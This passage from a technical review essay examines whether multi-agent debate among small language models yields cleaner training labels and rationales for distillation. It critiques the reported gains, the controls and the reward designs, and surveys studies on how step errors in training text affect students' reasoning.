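When a third dataset, MathQA, is included, imitation lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and preference pairs raised it by 13.9. The gains from preference pairs are large given that there was no answer key and many of the labels were wrong. Before training, the majority answer of three debating Qwen-2B agents was right on only 49.6% of GSM8K test questions. In 45.6% of the debates, no two agents agreed, so the label was a random pick from three answers. If the training labels were about as accurate, about half of them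 were false, yet the model's accuracy nearly doubled.

The random labels were probably wrong in many different ways, which would have limited the damage. But the models also learned to finish within 256 tokens and state a readable answer, which doesn't depend on correct labels. Untrained Qwen-2B scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would give 20%, so most of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. After training on three sets of math questions, its score was 59.6 points higher. Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persist without the token limit and attribute most of them to better reasoning. Still, the headline gains are a poor guide to how much a model that already formats its answers well would improve.

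Samanta and colleagues also replaced the consensus labels with correct answers. Llama-8B, trained with rewards and tested in debate, scored 44.8% on MATH and 84.2% on GSM8K with consensus labels, and 48.6% and 83.2% with the answer key. The researchers call the two comparable, which is fair for GSM8K. The gap on MATH may be chance, since the test has only 500 questions, but one would expect an answer key to help more on MATH, where the debaters are more often wrong.

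Another comparison replaced the debate with a vote on the first-round answers. Averaged over four models and two tests, preference training raised accuracy by 13.3 points with the debate and 5.7 with the vote. This is one of the largest advantages for debate in any experiment with a comparable control. However, a debate produces six responses, and the vote apparently used only three. The second round also gives an agent that reached its token limit another 256 tokens, which could make a large difference for models that often fail to finish. A vote over six independent responses would have been a better control.

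The debate version also included the peers' responses in the training prompts. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy of the agents' first answers on GSM8K by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, so most of the advantage must come from something else. Phi-4B gains 6.9 points on MATH in this comparison but nothing in the main results, although the training seems to be the same.

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify a model's existing biases and does not directly supervise intermediate steps. Their experiments measure agreement and accuracy, but not how often training strengthened a shared false belief.

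### Debate, Train, Evolve

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) first tried to improve the debate. With the usual prompt, they often saw agents give up correct answers for confident wrong ones, which they call sycophancy. The rate averaged over 28% for smaller models. The agents also preferred longer rationales, whether or not the logic was sound.

Their alternative is a prompt called reflect-critique-refine. Each agent looks for errors in its own reasoning, then criticizes the rationales of exactly two peers. It may change its answer only if it adds at least one reasoning step that no agent has written. In the 22-game example, B would have to examine C's rationale even though both answered 15, which gives it a better chance of noticing the 14 losses.

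Compared with the usual debate prompt, this one raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Sycophancy, which Srivastava and colleagues define in the preprint as switching to a wrong answer without adding new reasoning, fell from 28% to 13% on GSM-Plus. Part of that fall may be due to the definition, because it excludes an agent that adds a new but worthless sentence and then copies a wrong answer. The researchers did not measure whether the prompt reduced step errors.

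After the debate, a procedure assembles one rationale from the transcript. It keeps steps that occur in more than one agent's response and steps that introduce a new symbolic manipulation. It doesn't check whether a step is true, so it keeps a false premise shared by two agents and could keep C's "22 − 8 = 14 losses" as a new manipulation.

The main training method does not appear to use this rationale, however. It is reinforcement learning, in which the student writes eight solutions per question and each solution $y$ earns

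$$r = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer} = \tilde{y}] + 0.5\,f(y) + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the consensus label, $f(y)$ measures whether the solution has the required format, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Under this formula, the only part of the debate that affects the student is the debaters' final answer, and the student's own reasoning is not checked. The last term favours short solutions. A 60-token solution receives 0.30 from it, and a 240-token solution receives 0.07.

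### Gains and losses after one round

Srivastava and colleagues trained six models and compared each with its earlier self and with a three-agent debate:

| Accuracy, % | GSM-Plus: before | Debate | After | GSM8K: before | Debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.00 | 53.33 | 55.92 | 62.77 | 72.33 | 73.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61.75 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 84.08 | 85.14 | 86.05 |
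| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.62 | 74.17 | 74.71 | 90.67 | 91.21 | 88.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 71.79 | 77.25 | 78.88 | 92.80 | 93.33 | 93.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.67 | 51.12 | 53.79 | 72.55 | 73.84 | 75.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.62 | 60.79 | 66.17 | 81.73 | 82.18 | 86.81 |

The students gained an average of 8.92 points on GSM-Plus, and all of them ended with higher scores than the debate. They answer alone, unlike the team of models in Multiagent Finetuning, so their gains come from changes to their weights.

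The GSM-Plus result may be inflated, though. The training pool contained 10,552 questions, eight versions of each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. The 2,400 GSM-Plus test questions derive from the same problems, so the students may have trained on close variants of the test questions or on the questions themselves. Training on GSM8K's separate training questions is a cleaner test, and it raised GSM-Plus accuracy by an average of 5.1 points according to the published table, or 5.8 according to the text.

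Much of the benefit also came from questions that the agents never debated. When Srivastava and colleagues trained three of the Qwen models only on questions where the agents had exchanged at least one round of criticism, the average gain on GSM-Plus was 4.8 points. Adding the questions on which the agents had agreed immediately raised the gain to 9.3 points. The second dataset was larger, so the difference does not show that debated questions are worse for training. But immediate agreement requires no debate, and none of the training comparisons uses labels from an ordinary vote.

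Training students to imitate the debate answers worked poorly here too. Supervised fine-tuning raised GSM-Plus accuracy from 42.0% to 47.3% for Qwen-1.5B, but lowered it from 61.8% to 58.3% for the 3B model and from 68.6% to 67.9% for the 7B model. As in the experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Samanta and colleagues, students generally gained more from writing their own solutions or comparing good solutions with bad ones than from copying the debaters' text.

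Qwen-7B was the only student that got worse on GSM8K, losing 2.35 points. Srivastava and colleagues inspected the training material and concluded that it relied too much on shortcuts that hurt the model on easier questions. Wrong labels alone probably didn't cause the drop, since the debates were right slightly more often than the model had been before training. If the student learned only through the reward, the shortcuts seem at least as likely to come from the preference for short solutions as from the debaters' reasoning. Training the same model without the length term would test this.

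### The second round

A second round of debate and training improved scores little and often lowered them. Qwen-1.5B lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus, though it stayed well above its original level. Across both tests, models with at least 7 billion parameters fell an average of 0.92 points from their best earlier score, and smaller models fell an average of 1.6.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, caused by the small models moving too far from their earlier versions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive versions of Qwen-1.5B, which they used to measure this movement, was 0.37 at a sampling temperature of 1.0, 0.19 at 0.4 and 0.11 at zero. Accuracy held up better at the lower temperatures, and lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 recovered up to 76% of the lost performance.

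A model that generates its own labels may also stop improving, because once it has adopted its debaters' consensus, a new debate mostly produces answers it would already give. This would fit the results of Multiagent Finetuning, where the single model stalled, but neither study reports whether the labels became more or less accurate from round to round.

The reward in Debate, Train, Evolve does not use correct answers, but the team chose the lower temperatures after measuring accuracy on GSM8K and GSM-Plus. A developer without any labelled questions could not have chosen them this way, and might not have noticed that the second round was doing harm.

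### MADA-RL: critics rewarded for corrections

Two other methods also train small models on interaction between copies, without a larger model taking part. Both use the correct answers.

MADA-RL, by Pulici and colleagues, again has three generators and three critics, but its rewards depend on whether an answer matches the known one. It also starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so a stronger teacher was involved at an earlier stage.

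Its main idea is to judge a critic by how much it improves on the generators. The critic's advantage is

$$A_C = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G) + R_{\text{len}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of generators that were right, and $R_{\text{len}}$ is a small adjustment for length. Leaving length aside, if one of three generators was right, a right critic gets 1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. If all three were right, a right critic gets nothing and a wrong one gets −2. This rewards corrections and punishes spoiled answers, but a developer can compute it only with an answer key. With consensus labels, a critic that correctly overruled a wrong majority would lose points.

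Across five sets of math problems, training raised the accuracy of debating agents from 39.9% to 41.9%. The accuracy of the generators alone went from 36.1% to 36.7%, which is within the margin of error. As in Multiagent Finetuning, most of the improvement disappears when the agents don't debate at test time.

Pulici and colleagues point out that their critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested, but the margin is small. The untrained model did so on 18.5%, and a rival model that was no more accurate than the untrained one reached 19.3%. The version that used an ordinary advantage instead of theirs scored 41.1%, not significantly lower than 41.9%.

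### COALITION: a second opinion from a sibling model

*It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes COALITION, a method that uses two variants of one small model. The variants differ because each first trains on a different half of a general instruction dataset, which includes 140,000 examples with ready-made rationales. For each new question, each variant writes a rationale, then revises both its own and the other's.

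Another copy of the model scores every rationale $\hat{R}$ by the probability it gives to the correct answer $A$ after reading the question $I$ and the rationale:

$$\hat{l} = \pi(A \mid I, \hat{R})$$

The variants then train to prefer higher-scoring rationales. Training uses a pair of rationales only if the better one makes the correct answer more likely than no rationale would. No stronger model judges the text, but both scoring the rationales and selecting the pairs require the answer key. The score measures how much a rationale helps in reaching the answer, not whether its steps are true.

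In one printed example, Sylvie earns $600 a month and gets a yearly raise of $60 once she has been with her company for five years. The question asks for her annual salary after three more years. One variant correctly adds three raises to get $780 a month but doesn't convert this to an annual salary. When it revises its own rationale, it compounds the raises and makes an arithmetic error. When the other variant revises the rationale, it multiplies by 12 and reaches the correct $9,360. However, it also changes the sound account of the raises to a doubtful one, in which Sylvie gets one raise on completing five years and only two more in the next three, which does not fit a yearly raise. Patnaik and colleagues mark this rationale as correct.

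As a control, the experiments with Llama-3-8B compare revision by the other variant with revision by the same one. On GSM8K, the two variants scored 77.3% and 77.2% without revision, 77.4% and 77.2% after revising their own rationales, and 79.9% and 79.5% when the other variant did the revising. Over all five test sets, self-revision added an average of 0.3 points, and revision by the other variant added another 1.4. So a reviser with slightly different training can help even if it comes from the same base model. However, this is a single revision rather than a debate, and both variants had learned from the answer key which revisions to prefer.

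Patnaik and colleagues also tried training without an answer key. They had the model rate the rationales itself and dropped the check on whether a rationale made the correct answer more likely. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.1% to 73.2%, below the 75.9% that the original model achieved with no rationale. Accuracy was below this no-rationale baseline on four of the five test sets. They did not try consensus labels instead, so agreement between variants might have worked better than a small model's ratings of its own text.

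## Audits of the steps that distilled students write

The case for debate ultimately assumes that training on cleaner rationales leads students to make fewer errors in their own steps. Some researchers have checked students' steps, but only for students trained without debate. Their results give little reason to expect that cleaner training text is enough to reduce these errors.

### More right answers, more wrong steps

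Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write rationales for MedQA, a set of four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. They kept the rationales that reached the right answer, trained Qwen3-8B on them, and tested it on 1,273 new questions. The student's accuracy, scored on its most common answer across 64 attempts per question, rose from 74.7% before training to 84.4% after. Its step error rate also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, according to Kimi-K2.6, a judge model that labelled the steps of one response per question.

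The student also wrote shorter rationales after training. Correct steps per question fell from about 5.6 to about 3.2, while wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to about 3.2, so the error rate did not rise only because the student left out easy steps. Other common measures did not reveal the problem. The student's confidence matched its accuracy better than before, and it used cautious words such as "may" about as often.

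The answers improved mainly because the student shifted between options that it already chose some of the time. Training turned 159 wrong majority answers into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 cases, the right option had been the runner-up. The accuracy of a single answer rose by only 3.4 points. A small shift among four options can change the majority answer without any improvement in the reasoning. The step error rate still rose by 10.9 points on the questions where the right option had been the runner-up.

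The teacher's step error rate on the test questions was 17.3%. If the student had made only the errors it picked up from the teacher, its rate would have been about the same. The student's other 33 points of error must have another source, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it learned to write like an expert without knowing enough medicine to get each claim right. If so, a debate that halved the errors in the teacher's text might remove only a small part of the student's errors.

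When a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, wrote the rationales, the student's step error rate rose less, to 41.1%, but its accuracy also rose less, to 78.8%. Jiang and colleagues give no error rate for this teacher's rationales, but they also tested Qwen3-14B as a student, and before training 31.5% of its steps were wrong on 500 of the questions. It therefore seems to have made more step errors than the stronger teacher, even though its student made fewer. Qwen3-8B may be able to imitate text from a model in its own family more accurately. However, two other judge models found little or no difference between the two students (1.7 points in the same direction and 0.4 in the other). It is safer to conclude only that the teacher with the lower step error rate did not produce a student with a lower rate.

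### How far to trust the judges

When another judge model, GLM-4-32B, labelled the steps, the student's error rate was 9.7% before distillation and 17.3% after. With Hunyuan-A13B as judge, the rates were 18.2% and 26.0%. Both models left more than half of the steps unlabelled. If all those steps were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi left only about 9% of steps unlabelled, and its increase is about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or wrong.

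Kimi might have penalized the trained student for its style, or for exploring options that the answer key ruled out. To test the first possibility, Jiang and colleagues had the untrained student's steps rewritten as flowing prose and the trained student's as a numbered outline. Kimi still marked 26.1% of the untrained student's steps and 47.7% of the trained student's as wrong. When Kimi could not see the answer key, the rates were 28.8% and 46.2%.

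A clinical expert also graded 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert found errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before distillation, 40.7% of its steps afterward, and 2.4% of the teacher's steps. The sample is small, so the 13-point rise could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the judges' results. The expert found so few errors in the teacher's text that a debate could have removed hardly any.

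### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and other tests. The MedQA rows below cover 500 questions, and accuracy refers to a single answer:

| Student and test | Accuracy, % | Step errors, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
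| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

Step accuracy fell less for larger Qwen students, perhaps because they had already learned more of the medicine needed to write in the teacher's style. Mistral-7B is the only student whose steps improved on MedQA. It started so far behind that it probably learned some medicine from the teacher's text. But the judge left 14.9% of its steps unlabelled after training, compared with 0.1% before, and if all of those were wrong, its error rate would not have changed.

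On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, the change in step errors was too small to interpret, and it becomes a rise of 1.1 points if every question counts equally. The student had little room to improve on this test, and its rationales were short and closely tied to the answer.

GSM8K matters more here because so many debate experiments use it. The teacher's steps were wrong slightly more often than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%). After training, the student's steps were wrong more often than either, and its accuracy had not improved. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate this result from their main claim about clean teachers. It is one of the more hopeful cases for debate, because the student trained on steps worse than its own, and better steps might have prevented some of the damage.

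### Correct rationales and wrong answers

Grading by a judge model leaves some doubt about which steps are correct. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, avoided this doubt by generating rationales with fixed rules. Each rationale names the type of question and quotes the fact that answers it. Some students trained on correct rationales and others on rationales with the wrong type and the wrong fact, but every rationale ended in the right answer.

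| Accuracy, % | No rationale | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping events | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, overlapping events | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping events | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
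| Llama-3.2-1B, short stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct rationales led to better answers than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven cases and worse answers in three. In one printed example, the question is where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University, and the answer is the History Museum of Armenia. The Llama-3.2-1B student trained on incorrect rationales cites his job at a Royal Air Force college but still answers with the museum.

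The experiment encourages this behaviour because its training text always follows a false rationale with a right answer, so the student learns to answer from the question and disregard the rationale it has just written. A teacher's ordinary mistakes, however, often lead to wrong answers. These results are therefore better evidence of how easily a student can bypass its own reasoning than of the harm that such mistakes do.

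Students trained on correct rationales often wrote a correct rationale but gave a wrong answer. The reported rates on questions about overlapping events are 51.8% for Llama-3.2-1B and 42.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. The paper describes these as shares of all test questions, but only 39% of Llama's rationales named the right type of question, so Llama's 51.8% is probably a share of its correct rationales. The rates were above 90% on questions from web searches and about 5% on questions about short stories.

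Bhambri and colleagues also trained students on DeepSeek-R1's rationales for the questions about overlapping events, keeping only rationales with right answers. These students were more accurate than students trained on the verified rationales, and R1's rationales gave the best results of all for every student except Qwen3-8B. Human readers, however, rated the verified rationales 4.9 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer, and R1's 3.3. Nobody checked the steps in R1's rationales. They are also long, while a verified rationale has about two sentences. The extra detail may explain why R1's rationales trained better students, so this comparison does not show that correctness is unimportant.

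### Training text without any errors

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested whether a student that never saw a false step in training would still write one. They used computer-generated word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step, and trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on valid rationales only. On problems of the lengths seen in training, the models' answers were almost always right and their steps almost always valid.

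The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On problems that needed 23, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid rationale. More than half of these rationales had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in some step. C's rationale in the 22-game example similarly gives a correct result, 14, the wrong label. So even with perfect training text, a student's steps may be unreliable on problems harder than the ones it learned from. These models were very small, though, and had no other training.

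The same researchers gave other models rationales from unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of ordinary test questions correctly, mostly because they could solve short problems without a useful rationale. On problems with 15 operations, their accuracy was only 20%, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. The content of the rationale therefore mattered on problems that needed one.

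### Shuffled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested whether a rationale has to make sense at all. They trained three small models on a larger model's rationales for multiple-choice questions, sometimes with the words in random order and sometimes with the answer placed first. Averaged over the three students and three tests, their results are:

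| Training text | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |

Shuffled rationales still help the student, but only when the answer comes first. The student can then answer without writing a rationale, so the rationale only serves as extra information during training. A few words chosen for their influence on the answer worked about as well as the full text. When the student has to write the rationale before it answers, as it usually does in the debate experiments, training on shuffled text makes it perform far worse than training on answers alone.

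A milder disturbance did less harm in experiments by Puduppully and colleagues. A model trained on rationales with 10% shuffling scored 60.1% on the 23-operation problems, slightly higher than the model trained on clean text, even though none of its rationales passed the check. With 30% shuffling, accuracy fell to 27.8%. However, shuffled text does not closely resemble a teacher's mistakes, because a false statement is usually fluent and in the right place.

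### Planted errors

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, deliberately put false statements into training text. They distinguish static errors, which they add to a finished solution, from dynamic errors, which enter during the calculation and affect every later line. In the 22-game problem, "22 − 8 = 17" would be a static error if the next step still halved 14, and a dynamic error if it halved 17.

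Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on worked arithmetic. It learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every training solution were subject to static errors, but it learned nothing at 90%. Dynamic errors did more damage. Above a rate of 50%, they destroyed performance on all tasks. When the task was finding the median of a list, the model had trouble learning to divide by two once the rate passed 30%. Havrilla and Iyer think a model can get past a static error by relying on the intact lines around it, whereas a dynamic error leaves no intact lines after it.

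Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did something similar with a much larger student, Qwen2.5-32B, and long solutions to hard math problems. They replaced digits at random, used solutions with wrong answers, or rearranged the steps:

| Training text | Average accuracy on four math tests, % |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
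| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |

Nonsensical content in the training solutions did the student little harm as long as the order of the argument stayed intact. The student could already do arithmetic, so it probably learned how to organize a long solution and used its own knowledge to fill in the numbers. The effect of wrong answers is uncertain, because three problems on a 30-question test account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between training on right-answer solutions and training on wrong-answer ones.

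Training on wrong solutions instead of correct ones lowered accuracy much more when the student could not already do the task. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained three models that could solve almost none of the puzzles in Countdown, where the aim is to combine given numbers into a target number. The models solved 16% to 21% of new puzzles after training on solutions that missed the target, compared with 34% to 38% after training on solutions that hit it. On MATH, by contrast, a 2-billion-parameter student learned more from a stronger model's wrong-answer solutions than from correct human-written ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the many valid steps in the wrong-answer solutions and to a style closer to the student's own.

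*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) reports that students trained on everything a teacher wrote outperformed students trained only on the rationales that reached correct answers. Filtering reduces the amount of training text, which may explain part of the difference.

Errors in a prompt may do more harm than errors in training data. When GPT-4 was given six worked additions in its prompt, its accuracy on new additions fell steadily toward zero as more of the examples contained random digits. Havrilla and Iyer, however, had found that fine-tuning on such examples did almost no harm. *Trace-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also reports cases where a teacher's arithmetic errors reached a small model through its prompt. Debaters' prompts include their peers' work, so a peer's false step may mislead them more than it would mislead a student later trained on it.

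### The few steps that decide an answer

*Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student repeats the teacher's wording almost exactly but gets a number wrong. There are two magenta chargers and three silver ones on the floor, and someone removes everything magenta. The student writes that two silver chargers are left instead of three. The ordinary loss gives that number no more weight than any other token.

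To find the decisive words, Dai and colleagues have the teacher write two similar rationales for each question, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. They treat the words that differ as the key steps, which make up about 4.7% of the text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the student goes through a second stage in which only these words count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{key}} = -\alpha \sum_{t \in K^+} \log p_\theta(r^+_t \mid r^+_{<t}, x) + \beta \sum_{t \in K^-} \log p_\theta(r^-_t \mid r^-_{<t}, x)$$

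Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the right and wrong rationales, and $K^+$ and $K^-$ are the positions of their key words. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.025$, training mostly teaches the student to write the key words of the right rationale and only slightly penalizes it for writing those of the wrong one.

With GPT-3.5 as teacher and LLaMA2-7B as student, ordinary distillation gave an average accuracy of 41.8% on five tests. Adding rationales that the teacher had corrected after seeing the answer raised it to 44.3%, and the second stage raised it to 46.5%. *Beyond Imitation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes a control student that received all the same text through ordinary training, with the wrong rationales marked. That student reached 43.8%, so the emphasis on key words seems to add two or three points beyond the effect of the extra data.

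The 4.7% measures how much the teacher changed to reach a different answer, which is only a rough guide to what decides the original answer. The earlier version also concludes that the student learns more from logical errors than from errors of knowledge or calculation, but the averages (44.9%, 44.6% and 44.5%) are too close to support this. GPT-4 rated the students' rationales as closer in quality to the teacher's after the second stage, but nobody counted the false steps in them.

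*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) looks for decisive steps in the student's mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 finds where a student's solution goes wrong, and the student trains on corrections whose opening steps it can probably reproduce. This method gave the highest average accuracy of those compared, for two students on five tests. A debate can target the student's mistakes in a comparable way only if the student takes part.

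### Two readings of the evidence

The evidence suggests that step errors in training data matter for accuracy when the student needs the step to reach the answer. Flawed text greatly reduced accuracy on Countdown, on long synthetic problems, and when errors carried through a calculation. Students coped with random digits, wrong final answers and even rationales about the wrong facts, but most of them could already do much of the task or could answer without using the rationale.

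This is not very encouraging for debate as a source of training text when an answer key is available. An error that carries through a calculation usually makes the final answer wrong, so an answer filter removes most such errors without debate. The remaining errors are more often local ones, like C's 14 losses, that no later step depends on. Debate might remove some of them, but they seem to reduce students' accuracy only slightly.

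Such errors still matter to anyone who reads the reasoning or trains another model on it. Distillation did the most damage to students' steps in medicine, where a right answer leaves many claims in the rationale unchecked. Cleaner training text would be most valuable there, but the teacher in Jiang and colleagues' experiments had a low error rate, which suggests that most of the problem is that the student lacks the knowledge to reproduce the teacher's reasoning.

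Neither reading covers errors that debaters share. The planted digits were random, so the tolerance found by Havrilla and Iyer, and by Li, Cao and colleagues, may not extend to one false premise repeated in hundreds of rationales. Researchers could test this directly by planting one false rule at the same rate as random errors and counting how often the student uses it.

### The missing audit

None of these audits used rationales from a debate, and the ratings of AgentArk's students did not include a student trained on independent samples. It is therefore still unclear whether debate makes a student's steps more reliable.

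To test whether debated rationales reduce errors in the steps that students write, researchers would have to train one student on debated rationales and another on independent ones, then grade the steps in both the training text and the students' output. Without grades for the training text, a null result could mean either that debate had not reduced the errors in that text or that training on text with fewer errors had not helped the student.

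The result would be much easier to interpret with a third student, trained on the independent rationales after experts or a stronger model had corrected as many false steps as they could find. If this student wrote no fewer false steps than the one trained on the uncorrected rationales, using debate to clean the training text would have little point. If it wrote far fewer, the difference would give a rough idea of how much debate could achieve.

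The MedQA test is large enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point difference between two students' step error rates, judging by the margin of error that Jiang and colleagues report for their own before-and-after comparison. That calculation leaves out chance differences between training runs, so each student would need several runs. An expert would also have to grade far more than 150 steps.
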